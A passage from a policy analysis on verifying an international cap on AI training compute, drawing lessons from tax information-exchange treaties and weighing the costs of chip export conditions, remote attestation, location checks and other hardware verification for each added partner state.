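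Counts of chips delivered would still be useful evidence. They are much harder to falsify than a report on what the chips computed, because the manufacturer, the shipper and the importing country's customs service each keep separate records. If the United States gave China a list of how many chips had gone to each Emirati site, China could compare it with Emirati import records and with satellite estimates of each site's power. If all three agreed, China would have a reasonable idea of what each site could train, but not of what it had trained.

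The United States would hesitate to give China a list of where exported chips are, because the list would also reveal the most valuable targets. The United States and Russia accepted a similar risk under New START, when they exchanged databases of their nuclear forces every six months. A third party could hold the records instead. The United States handed the checking of many of its nuclear exports to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

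More simply, the UAE, as the host state, could give China the same reports it gives the United States and admit Chinese officers on the same terms as American ones. Washington could not make this offer itself, because only the UAE can consent to the officers' entry. But a buyer that depends on American chips would want Washington's approval first, and the draft letter on China's AI framework suggests how Washington might respond if it had no agreement with China.

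### China as a second hub

China could try to attach its own conditions to the AI technology it supplies. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted Chinese models abroad, so a Saudi company that wanted to run one in its own data centre might have to accept Chinese terms, which could include reports and visits. ChinaTalk noted that exporters must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance while the final list is pending, so Beijing would at least know who had received them.

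With two hubs, the eight-state example has 13 links, six of them between China and the third states. China's draft export controls would not create most of those six. They do not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, they exempt technology that developers have already published, and they promise simpler licensing for open-source exports. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, many foreign users could download them without signing anything. The commerce ministry has also said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

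The controls would also give China influence over the deployment of finished Chinese models, whereas the relevant activity is training frontier models. A developer in Abu Dhabi who trains one on Nvidia chips needs nothing on the Chinese list. China's control over rare earths and other critical minerals gives it more influence over the chip industry, but would be a clumsy way to gain entry to one data centre.

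Two suppliers acting separately would check different sites. American officers would visit the buildings with American chips, and Chinese officers those with Chinese technology. If Washington made every state choose one supplier, as the draft letter implied for AI frameworks, each of the six would have a single link, making seven in total with the one between the United States and China. Neither power would then see what the other's customers were doing.

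To reach 13, the two governments would have to put the same clause in their export licences, requiring the buyer to admit officers from both. If each hub visited each site once a year, there would be 340 visits, compared with 220 if only the supplier visited. The extra 120 visits would give China first-hand evidence from sites full of American chips. Each host government would still have to consent to the Chinese teams, as Belgium consented to Soviet teams, and the supply of chips would be the main inducement.

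## From bilateral tax treaties to multilateral information exchange

Chip export conditions could link every third state to Washington, and perhaps to Beijing, but India and the UAE would still get no information about each other. Tax offices have a similar problem on a larger scale. A French resident can keep money in any of some 200 countries, and the French tax office would like information from all of them. Governments first tried to get it through bilateral treaties. Since 2014 most have used a single agreement that each pair of governments activates separately, and more than a hundred jurisdictions, including territories such as Jersey, now exchange bank data every year.

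### Twelve treaties each

When a person lives in one country and earns income in another, both countries may want to tax that income. A double-taxation treaty settles which of them may tax it, and usually requires their tax authorities to share information. Countries have signed more than 3,000 of these treaties, but 200 countries can form 19,900 pairs, so most pairs have none.

Tax havens, which earn fees by looking after foreigners' money, mostly declined to share bank information until the financial crisis. In April 2009 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, said each haven should sign at least 12 information treaties, and listed 42 havens that fell short. The G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions. Within five days every haven had promised to sign 12, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. Havens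 signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year (Johannesen and Zucman 2014, *The End of Bank Secrecy?*).

Almost a third of the havens' treaties in 2009 were with other havens. These counted towards the required twelve just as a treaty with France or Germany did, but they didn't help the countries that were losing tax revenue. Coverage also stayed low. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that a full network between the 52 havens and the rest of the world would need about 11,000 treaties. They found 1,025 cases by mid-2011 in which a new treaty, an amendment or a change in a haven's own law had made information exchange with a partner possible.

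A numerical target for AI inspection agreements would probably have the same effect. If every host state had to sign three agreements, Saudi Arabia could sign with the UAE, India and France and never admit an American or Chinese inspector.

The treaties of 2009 were few, and they were also weak because a tax office could request information only about a particular taxpayer and had to show that it already had grounds for suspicion. The United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties from 2006 to 2010, although one Swiss bank admitted in 2008 that it had over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

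### Where the deposits went

To measure the treaties' effect, Johannesen and Zucman used normally confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which gathers banking statistics from central banks. The figures showed the deposits that each country's residents held in each of 13 havens, every quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. Johannesen and Zucman compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that did not, allowing for lasting differences between pairs and for worldwide trends.

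A treaty between a country and a haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11%. Companies owned some of these deposits and had no reason to react, so if tax evaders held half, they moved roughly 22% of theirs. Little of that money seems to have returned to the owners' home countries. For each additional treaty a country signed, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2% in havens that had no treaty with it. Between 2007 and 2011, deposits rose by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. In one case reported in newspapers, a wealth manager advised one of the richest people in France to move $160 million from undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, because none of the three had agreed to share information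 with France.

The 11% fall is fairly well supported. The treaties didn't affect deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with household tax evasion, so a general decline in the havens that signed probably doesn't explain the fall. The evidence that money moved to other havens is weaker, because the effect disappeared in a stricter test that controlled for each year's events in every country and every haven. Still, the stable total and the gains of havens with few treaties suggest that money did move.

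Johannesen and Zucman concluded that a single multilateral agreement would work better than treaties signed one at a time. Under the twelve-treaty rule, a haven that stopped at twelve could attract customers from havens that signed more. A partial network of AI agreements would likewise reward the least cooperative host country, since a developer can rent chips abroad almost as easily as a saver can open an account there.

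### An American hub

Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010, and it took effect in 2014. Foreign banks must report the accounts of American taxpayers, and the United States withholds 30% of certain payments to banks that refuse. Since most large banks need access to American markets, few could afford to refuse. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), an evidence review written for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre, reports that 113 countries have FATCA agreements. This hub-and-spoke system needs only 113 links, each between the United States and one other country, whereas linking every pair of the 114 states would take 6,441.

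Most of the information exchanged under FATCA agreements flows to the United States. According to OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025), in one type of agreement the United States acknowledges that it needs to reach an equivalent level of exchange and commits to pursue the necessary rules. It has not reached that level. American banks report the income they pay to foreign customers, but the agreements don't require them to report balances or identify the owners of companies that hold accounts.

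Like the conditions on chip exports, FATCA depends on access to something other countries badly want, and it requires little of the hub. It could not have given France any information about French money in Singapore.

### One text, switched on pair by pair

In 2014 the OECD and the G20 agreed on a multilateral standard for automatic exchange of information (AEOI), the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which OECD documents also call the AEOI Standard. Banks ask their customers where they are resident for tax and report foreign residents' accounts to the local tax office. Once a year that office passes the data to the customers' countries of residence, without waiting for a request.

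Suppose that France and the UAE want to exchange data. They would go through five steps:

1. Both join the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, a treaty whose Article 6 allows its members to agree on automatic exchange.
2. Their tax authorities sign a second, more technical text, the *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information*. It fixes what they will send, including the customer's name, address and tax number, the account balance, and the year's interest and dividends.
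3. Each passes laws that make its banks collect this information.
4. Each notifies the OECD's secretariat that its laws and its safeguards for confidential data are ready, and lists the partners it wants.
5. Once each has listed the other, the agreement takes effect between them, and the OECD adds the pair to a public list.

France still sends its data directly to the UAE, not to a central body. The common text only saves the two countries from negotiating their own terms, and the public list shows everyone else which pairs have active exchange relationships.

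Voluntary listing could have revived the problem of 2009, with havens listing only one another. To prevent this, participants had to promise to exchange information with every interested jurisdiction that met data confidentiality standards. The first 49 jurisdictions to start had activated more than 99% of the possible relationships among themselves by the time they began, according to the OECD's *First automatic CRS exchanges between 49 jurisdictions to take place* (2017).

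To receive data, a jurisdiction must be able to keep it confidential, and reviewers check this both before and after its first exchange. A jurisdiction with serious problems has to fix them before it can receive anything. Members can also choose to send data without receiving any, which suits places with no income tax.

### The size of the network

The competent-authority agreement grew from 51 signatories in October 2014 to 126 in March 2025, according to the OECD's *Signatories of the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* (2025). By December 2025, 116 jurisdictions were exchanging data and 13 more had promised to start by 2028. In 2024 they exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion (OECD, *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances*, 2025).

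The latest official count, from the OECD's *CRS information*, is more than 5,400 active relationships among just over 120 jurisdictions in March 2024. The OECD probably counts each pair once, because its table adds up to about 8,400 separate transmissions that year. If so, about three-quarters of the 7,140 pairs possible among 120 jurisdictions were active.

Seven of the eight states in the eight-state example are members.

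| State | Signed the common text | Partners it sent data to in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | None under the CRS |
| China | December 2015 | 81 |
| UAE | February 2017 | 81 |
| Saudi Arabia | November 2016 | 85 |
| United Kingdom | October 2014 | 88 |
| India | June 2015 | 87 |
| France | October 2014 | 87 |
| Japan | October 2015 | 87 |

The multilateral tax information exchange does not link the United States and China, the pair an AI limit would need most. But China, India and the Gulf states have shown they will send sensitive records to more than 80 governments a year on standard terms.

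Members can also change the terms without renegotiating thousands of agreements. The OECD updated the standard in 2023 and wrote one addendum to the common text. By 3 March 2026, 72 jurisdictions had signed the addendum, according to Regfollower (2026), a tax news service. A jurisdiction whose laws are not ready can ask to keep sending data on the old terms temporarily, and each partner decides whether to accept. Of 124 jurisdictions, 84 planned to switch in 2027 and the rest up to three years later. A falling FLOP threshold would require such updates regularly. The parties to a training cap could tolerate three years of mixed terms less easily than tax offices can, because developers would go to states that still applied the old threshold.

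The network has also kept working after losing members. Curaçao suspended its exchanges in 2025 while it reviewed its data safeguards, and the OECD's table has no data for Russia from 2022 onwards, but other pairs of members kept exchanging information. Under the Open Skies Treaty, by contrast, a dispute between two members stopped everyone's regular flights in 2018.

States that adopt the same standard can still apply it differently. *A Call to Action* (Spengel, Casi and colleagues, 2019) compared the laws that 41 countries had passed to apply the Common Reporting Standard and recommended much closer standardisation. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty over terms such as "training run" and "cluster", which each state would have to write into its own law.

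### Changing old treaties with one instrument

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) created new information-exchange relationships, but governments also wanted to fix their thousands of existing double-taxation treaties, many of which companies were using to avoid tax. Renegotiating the treaties one by one would have taken decades, so in 2017 governments signed a multilateral instrument that amends each treaty by matching the two parties' choices about which changes to accept.

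Each signatory lists the treaties it wants to amend, and the instrument affects a treaty only if both parties to it have listed it. Some changes are compulsory, chiefly a rule that denies a treaty's benefits to arrangements set up mainly to obtain them. A state can opt out of most other changes, which then do not apply to any of its treaties. A few apply only where both states have opted in. For example, France and Japan accepted binding arbitration of disputes but India did not, so arbitration became part of the France–Japan treaty but not the France–India treaty.

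About a hundred jurisdictions have signed the instrument, though not the United States, and it has changed well over a thousand treaties. This has made the treaties harder to interpret. To work out a treaty's current terms, a lawyer has to compare the original text with the choices each of the two states made under the instrument, and states revise those choices. In December 2025 Finland filed an updated set that included corrections to its position on its treaty with Brazil, according to Orbitax's *OECD Tax News* (2026).

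If an AI regime began with bilateral agreements, it might also need a single instrument that could add the same reporting clause to all of them. The United States already has chip deals with the Gulf states, and a US–China limit would add agreements with host states like the one Washington made with Belgium in 1987. The limit would have to be one of the instrument's compulsory terms, since a state that opted out of it would become the obvious place to train.

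### Reviewing each member once

The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which has more than 170 members, checks whether jurisdictions keep their commitments. It reviews each member's laws first and then their effect in practice. According to the OECD's *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025), reviewers had made 966 recommendations on the laws of 118 jurisdictions, and governments had addressed 735 of them. The reviewers found 97% of the legal frameworks fully or substantially in order.

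Results in practice were worse. The first round of reviews, which assessed most jurisdictions in 2022, found 68 of 108 on track, 19 partially compliant and 21 non-compliant. The non-compliant jurisdictions included the Bahamas, Panama and the Seychelles, all well-known financial centres. Most non-compliant jurisdictions sent data every year but lacked a complete system for checking that their banks reported correctly. China, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom, India, France and Japan were all on track.

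The second round covers 99 jurisdictions and includes visits. Two officials from other members and someone from the secretariat spend several days with the tax office, the financial regulators and bank representatives. They also draw on yearly comments from the jurisdiction's exchange partners, and a group of 30 members must approve their report. By late 2025, a pool of 81 officials from 45 jurisdictions had made 91 visits. If each of the 99 jurisdictions had reviewed all the others, they would have needed 9,702 reviews.

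The visitors need so few resources because they check how the tax office supervises banks and leave the accounts themselves to national auditors. Since 2022 those auditors have carried out more than 2,400 in-depth reviews, found around 700 institutions that were substantially failing to comply, and identified 1.9 million accounts that banks had reported wrongly or not at all for 2022.

### What the common standard achieved

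The first studies of the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) again looked at deposits. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, used data for 2014 to 2017 to compare deposits in havens with deposits in other countries, which the CRS should not have reduced. They found that the CRS cut deposits in havens by 11.5%. The United States, which had not joined, emerged as an attractive place for the money.

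This looks no better than the 11% that Johannesen and Zucman found for the older treaties, but the two figures measure different things. The 11% is the effect on a single pair of countries compared with pairs that had no treaty, and much of the money that left went to another haven. The newer figure applies to havens as a group. Deposits are also a poor measure of the standard's success, because evaders can leave their money where it is and start paying tax on it.

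Parrinello reports more direct evidence from Denmark, where researchers used the tax authority's data. They found that Danes kept most of their offshore wealth offshore, but that the CRS had closed about 70% of the gap between the tax due on it and the tax paid. He cautions that other countries may not do as well, since Denmark's result depends on good data and a tax office able to use them. The Danish result is still the best evidence that broad coverage can succeed where scattered treaties failed.

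Havens still report about 40% less wealth than independent estimates of what they hold. One study that Parrinello summarises found that strict enforcement in a haven increased the repatriation of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response, which is a good reason to take the 21 non-compliant ratings seriously. Some evaders moved their money into assets that the standard didn't cover. Roughly $45 billion, about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British property.

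Reporting also fails when the customer controls the institution that reports. Leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man show that it did not have to report 81% of the wealth of customers from participating countries. The duty to report that wealth fell on funds, trust companies and similar firms. Customers controlled some of these firms, so they were in effect reporting on themselves.

The requirement to send data to receive it excludes some poorer countries, which may lack the necessary systems. Developing countries that do take part seem to benefit considerably. In 2024 they sent details of accounts worth €440 billion and received details of accounts worth €2.7 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026). An AI agreement could benefit a state such as India in a similar way, since it would declare relatively few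 data centres and learn about many.

### How data centres differ from bank accounts

Banks had to identify their customers and keep records of balances and interest long before the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), mostly under anti-money-laundering rules. The CRS specified which records to send and in what format. Nobody keeps comparable records of what AI chips compute. An AI agreement would first have to establish such records, which operators would regard as trade secrets.

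Tax information exchange covers 171 million accounts, so a mistake in one is trivial, and closing 70% of a tax gap is a great success. The eight states have 220 data centres, and a cap on training fails if one of them carries out a single illegal run, so a system that caught 70% of violations would be much less satisfactory.

A leak of AI verification data would also be more dangerous than a leak of tax data. Leaked bank records harm the customers and embarrass the government, but a leaked list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets. Confidentiality tests would therefore need to be stricter than those for tax, and a state might reasonably send national totals to every member but site details only to members that had passed the stricter test.

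The experience with third-party reporting transfers better. A bank can report honestly on its customers because it gains little from their tax evasion. Amazon and Oracle are in a similar position when they rent chips to Anthropic and OpenAI, although they have much more to lose if a large customer leaves. Google, which trains models on its own chips, would be reporting on itself, like the trust companies on the Isle of Man. Inspectors should probably spend more of their time on companies that both run the chips and train models on them.

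### Eight states under one text

Eight states would need 28 bilateral treaties, one for each pair. With a single multilateral treaty, each state would sign once, pass its own laws, take the confidentiality test and submit a list of partners. If every state listed all the others, the treaty would be active for all 28 pairs.

The arrangement could also start before every state was ready. Suppose India and China refused to list each other and the UAE at first failed the confidentiality test. The other 27 pairs would still work, though the UAE would send data to its seven partners and receive none. Of the 56 possible one-way data flows, 47 would be running. India and China could add their pair later without renegotiating the text.

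A training cap could not leave members entirely free to choose their partners, though. Every member would have to accept the cap, whichever partners it listed. The members would probably also insist that everyone activate its links with the United States and China, which would leave 15 of the 28 pairs optional. France and Japan, for example, might never activate theirs. The tax network's promise to exchange information with every interested partner that keeps data safe would be a stronger rule, and would stop a host from avoiding the states most likely to find violations.

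Peer review would add eight reviews, one for each national regulator. A Japanese and a Saudi official might examine how the British regulator checks data centres, how many it has visited and what it did when the figures were wrong. These reviews would be cheap and could expose a government that never checked. But Beijing would not accept an American regulator's word that OpenAI had kept to the cap, however good the regulator's procedures, so foreign inspectors would still have to enter the data centres.

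The common text could include inspection rights, which each pair of states would activate separately, as with data exchange. This would avoid 27 negotiations but would not reduce the number of visits. With all 28 pairs active and one visit a year to every foreign site, the eight states would make 1,540 visits. If they activated inspection rights only for the 13 pairs that include the United States or China, they would make 940. The total would fall to 340 only if the other six states also gave up their right to inspect the United States and China.

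## Automated hardware checks and the cost of each added partner

A common treaty text would not by itself reduce the work of visiting data centres, and several research groups want hardware to take over much of that work. If AI chips, or devices attached to them, produced reliable reports of their activity, a ninth government could read the same reports as the first eight at almost no extra cost. How close a treaty could come to this low cost depends on what each government has to do before it believes the reports.

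### How remote attestation works

In remote attestation, a chip sends a signed statement about its state, and someone far away checks it. Suppose the UAE has joined a US–China limit and an official in Beijing wants to know what software a chip in Abu Dhabi is running.

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker fixes a secret number, the private key, in the chip. Each chip has its own, with a matching public key that anyone may hold.
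2. The official's computer sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can reply with an old recording.
3. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its software, called a measurement. Changing one line of code changes the fingerprint.
4. The chip uses its private key to sign the fingerprint and the random number together.
5. The official's computer checks the signature with the public key, then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

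If both match, a chip holding that key was running approved software at that moment. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, according to Harack and colleagues. The official can repeat the question every few seconds, which leaves the operator little time to alter the chip unnoticed. A missing reply proves little, because AI chips often break down.

Approved software could also keep a log. Baker and colleagues describe certificates in which the chip signs a record of the code and data that produced a particular model. The chip would count its certificates so that the operator could not delete one unnoticed. An inspector could use the certificates to account for the site's chip-hours.

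Attestation cannot reveal a chip that verifiers don't know about. If someone has copied a chip's private key, another computer can sign in its place. The signature also doesn't protect against a fault that the manufacturer built into the chip. An operator could also disguise one program as another, and the certificate would record the disguised version. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises among the unsolved problems.

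### Finding where a chip is

Scher and Thiergart explain that the same signed reply can show roughly where a chip is if servers in several countries measure how long the reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, since the signal had to go there and back. A reply from a chip in western China, more than 2,000 km away, would take at least 13 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is but never closer, unless someone has copied its key.

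Any government could run its own timing servers to check where chips are, so extra partners would add little cost. Harack and colleagues note that a radius of several hundred kilometres is enough to show which country a chip is in, at least away from borders, and that exact locations would endanger military hardware.

Verifying a cap on training requires more than checking where chips are, because a chip can stay in Abu Dhabi all year and still be used there for an illegal training run.

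### Devices around the chip

Researchers have therefore proposed equipment that monitors a chip from outside. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a small secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. The device's enclosure might destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

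Network monitors would record samples or fingerprints of the data passing between servers, to compare with the work the operator has declared. They could not keep all the data, because a monitored link may carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues also consider power meters, which are simple but give only a rough estimate of how much computing took place.

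Harack and colleagues propose the most complete scheme. It needs narrow-purpose verification hardware in the operator's data centre and a second, neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard together, preferably in a country aligned with neither.

While the operator trains a model, the verification hardware fingerprints the data passing through the network and sends only the fingerprints to the other side. Later the operator sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, so the operator cannot substitute an innocent record. They then run the agreed tests, give both sides the result, and delete the data. The neutral centre relies on confidential computing, which lets a program use data that the machine's owner cannot read. In another version, chips with this feature would produce the fingerprints themselves.

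Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and deploy hardware outside the chip in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic. They expect that close monitoring might need one device per chip, or millions of devices, and that the best network monitors would require chip companies to redesign their own equipment.

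### What exists in 2026

| Design | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic attestation and confidential computing | Identity and software of a chip | On sale, for commercial use |
| Location by timing | Rough location | Feasible according to some, disputed by industry; no legal requirement |
| Workload certificates | Code and data behind a model | Limited open-source version |
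| Secure processor beside the chip | Whether the chip's work matches the declaration | Research |
| Network monitors | Whether traffic matches the declaration | Pilot on one rack |
| Neutral data centre | Whether full records pass agreed tests | Proposal |

The UK's AI Security Institute has already tried one of these commercial features, confidential computing, with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. But in April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed attestation strong enough for a treaty as still needing research and development, along with workload attestation, FlexHEG and meters that count a chip's operations.

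On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects already under way. Amodo is building a pilot that monitors the network traffic of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes some of their work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. A rack holds a few dozen chips, while a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses about 290,000 H100s.

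American legislators have concentrated on location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

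*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, and no location requirement for chips was law. Such a requirement might make a treaty cheaper, because chips in many countries would already have the location feature.

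### The cost of a ninth state

The cost of these systems has three parts. *F* is the fixed cost of designing, making and installing the equipment. *c* is the cost of giving one more government access to the readings. *e* is the cost to one government of examining another's hardware for itself.

If all *n* governments trust the same equipment, the total is *F* + *cn*. If each one examines the hardware in every other state, the total is *F* + *cn* + *en*(*n* − 1), and eight states would carry out 56 examinations. In an intermediate arrangement, the United States and China would examine everyone's hardware, including each other's, and the other six would accept their findings, which takes 14 examinations.

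The table uses invented figures: *F* is $1 billion, *c* is $5 million and *e* is $20 million.

| Who examines the hardware | Examinations among eight states | Total cost for eight | Added cost of a ninth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because all trust the equipment | 0 | $1,040 million | $5 million |
| The United States and China examine everyone's | 14 | $1,320 million | $45 million |
| Every state examines every other's | 56 | $2,160 million | $325 million |

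The claim that automation makes extra partners nearly free is true in the first row and badly wrong in the third. With fifteen states, universal examination would bring the total to about $5.3 billion, four-fifths of it for examinations. But the result depends heavily on *e*. If an examination cost $1 million, a ninth state would add only $21 million even with universal examination. Nobody has done such an examination on AI hardware, so *e* is a guess. The cost would also recur, since new generations of chips would need new devices or new checks.

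*F* isn't fixed either, because it grows with the number of chips. A $500 device on each of 290,000 chips would cost $145 million, which a frontier data centre could afford because it is less than 2% of the price of the chips at $30,000 each. A new partner with a million chips would still cost far more to equip than one with ten thousand, whoever examines the hardware.

The middle row may appeal to smaller states because a device that American and Chinese engineers have both taken apart is unlikely to contain a secret advantage for either country. Baker and colleagues argue similarly that a state with weak intelligence services might trust Washington to catch Beijing cheating, and Beijing to catch Washington, because each has every reason to try. But both powers might want the same thing, such as knowing what India is training, and India could not rule this out without examining the device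 for itself.

### Keys and permission

Checking a signed report requires only a public key, and giving that key to eight governments takes no more work than giving it to one. The governments still need a reason to believe that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Normally the chipmaker vouches for this and approves changes to the chip's basic software. With Nvidia chips in American data centres, an American company would be vouching for American compliance.

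Baker and colleagues suggest cancelling the chipmaker's authority and giving it to the verifier. They also propose that the two sides jointly create the list of approved fingerprints by starting up an approved system on a machine that protects each side's secrets. This is manageable with one verifier, but with seven, the governments would have to agree on who holds the authority, and each might want to approve every software update.

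Some designs slow or stop a chip unless it regularly receives a licence. An undeclared chip would soon become useless, but whoever issues the licences would have power over other countries' computers. Harack and colleagues point out that if every key holder has to sign each licence, each has a veto, and an attack on one place where a key is stored could block all future licences.

Requiring fewer signatures creates different problems. Suppose each of the eight states holds one key. If a licence needs five signatures, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan could together block China's licences. If it needs four, the same states could license their own runs without anyone else's approval. The treaty could require both an American and a Chinese signature. Neither power could then license its own runs without the other, but each could veto licences for any of the other seven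 states.

Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement, in which each state issues its own licences from a few machines that other governments can monitor. Those governments would see every licence but could not refuse one. This arrangement seems much easier to extend to new partners.

### Who made the chip, and how to check a sample

A government that distrusts a chip's manufacturer would want to look inside the chip. Harack and colleagues know of no way to do this for an advanced chip without destroying it, because tens of billions of transistors lie across dozens of layers. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking one apart gives no guarantee about another. China would have this difficulty with Nvidia's chips, the United States with Huawei's, and India possibly with both, since its data centres might contain chips from each company.

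Simple devices made with older manufacturing methods are much easier to examine, which is a strong reason to put the checks outside the AI chip. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in existing secure hardware, so governments would want to test even a simple device before relying on it.

Inspectors could take apart a random sample of the devices. The number they need depends on how many devices a cheat must alter, and therefore on the cap. Suppose a country has 2 million H100s with one device on each. A hidden 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 290,000 chips, or 14.5%. If the operator had altered the device on each of those chips, a sample of 20 would have a 96% chance of including at least one altered device. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 2,900 chips, so the same sample would have a 3% chance, and inspectors would have to destroy roughly 2,000 devices to reach 95%.

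Inspectors therefore need only a small sample under a high cap but a large one under a low cap. This assumes that a cheater has to alter a device for every chip. If one altered network gateway could conceal a whole cluster, inspectors would have to examine every gateway.

Repairs add to the work. If 5% of the chips at a site with 290,000 failed each year, the operator would replace about 40 a day. An operator who opened a sealed group of chips without supervision could change something else, so Harack and colleagues think inspectors might have to watch. One resident inspector could watch on behalf of every government, but if seven governments each insisted on their own inspector, they would add back most of the work that automation saved.

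### Secrets and disputed readings

The operator has its own reasons to examine the equipment, since a device supplied by a foreign government could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. If all seven foreign states brought their own devices, each host would have to check seven designs, adding another 56 examinations among the eight states.

Hosts could reduce the danger by keeping the devices off the internet and limiting what leaves the building. Power readings should be averages, because very frequent measurements can reveal data that the chips are processing. The tests in the neutral centre could produce a simple pass or fail result, which leaves little room to smuggle out a secret.

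Some of the tests are secret, because publishing them all would help a cheat prepare. Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could restrict what hidden tests may do, such as letting them run a model but not copy its internal numbers. If eight governments each used their own tests on the other seven, they would run 56 sets, each of which could leak a little information. One common set would cost less and leak less, but a state that helped write it would know how to pass.

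Hardware cannot determine the cause of an odd reading. A power meter might suggest that a data centre used 8% more electricity than its declared work required, and the operator might blame a heat wave. Baker and colleagues suggest responses that start with a request for clarification and can end with a temporary halt or a partial penalty. Where automated tests are inconclusive, Harack and colleagues would let a human assessor see the secret material in an isolated building and send out only a yes or no. The assessor might then have to accept restrictions on work or travel, possibly for years.

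With eight parties, seven foreign governments might interpret the same reading differently. If each of the 220 data centres had one false alarm a year and all seven foreign governments sent a team, they would make 1,540 visits, as many as under universal inspection without devices. Automation saves visits only if false alarms are rare or governments accept one another's investigations.

### Older and undeclared chips

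Many chips now in use lack the security features that attestation needs. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is a good argument for devices that can be added to existing chips, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such devices would work in every case. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off any chip whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors or approved equipment would confirm that it stayed off.

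This would make some new partners much more expensive than others. A Gulf state whose data centres contained only recent chips might join with modest changes. A state with both old American chips and new Chinese ones might need several kinds of device, and each partner might want to examine every kind.

Attestation does not directly address undeclared chips. The smugglers who brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China would not connect them to a treaty's servers. Location checks could help with chips sold in future, because officials would have a reason to look for a declared chip that stopped responding. Chips that stop working without a licence would help more, but only if manufacturers built in this feature before sale. To find chips already missing, governments would still need sales records, informants and intelligence, and a new partner would add its own missing chips to the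 search.

### One design, open to every partner

Adding states may take the least work if they all use the same device, designed in public. Baker and colleagues recommend designs that are simple, open-source and identical for all parties, perhaps developed jointly. Harack and colleagues note that American and Soviet teams created and tested nuclear verification equipment together during the Cold War. With a common design, much of the work would be done once per state instead of once per pair of states, so India would study one design instead of seven.

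Governments would still have to check that the devices in each country matched the design. They could do this together, taking one sample from each host while all the other governments watched. Suppose half of the $20 million examination pays for studying the design and half for sampling devices, and a joint sampling costs $20 million because so many teams attend. Eight states would then pay for eight design studies and eight samplings. The total would be $1,280 million, compared with $2,160 million for separate examinations. A ninth state would add $35 million to the joint total.

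Prizes for finding flaws could lower the cost further, because outside experts would do some of the testing for everyone. Chip companies rarely offer more than $100,000 even for a critical hardware flaw, so a treaty would need much larger prizes to compete with what a government might gain by keeping a flaw secret. Publishing the whole design would also help cheats look for flaws. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some of the checks confidential, but a new partner would have to take each confidential check on trust.

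*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, proposes a way to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves an AI cluster without a processor that both sides trust. If this works against a skilled state, it could make *e* much smaller. The reduction might be smaller with many parties, because if every government relied only on its own recorder, each data centre would contain seven foreign recorders.

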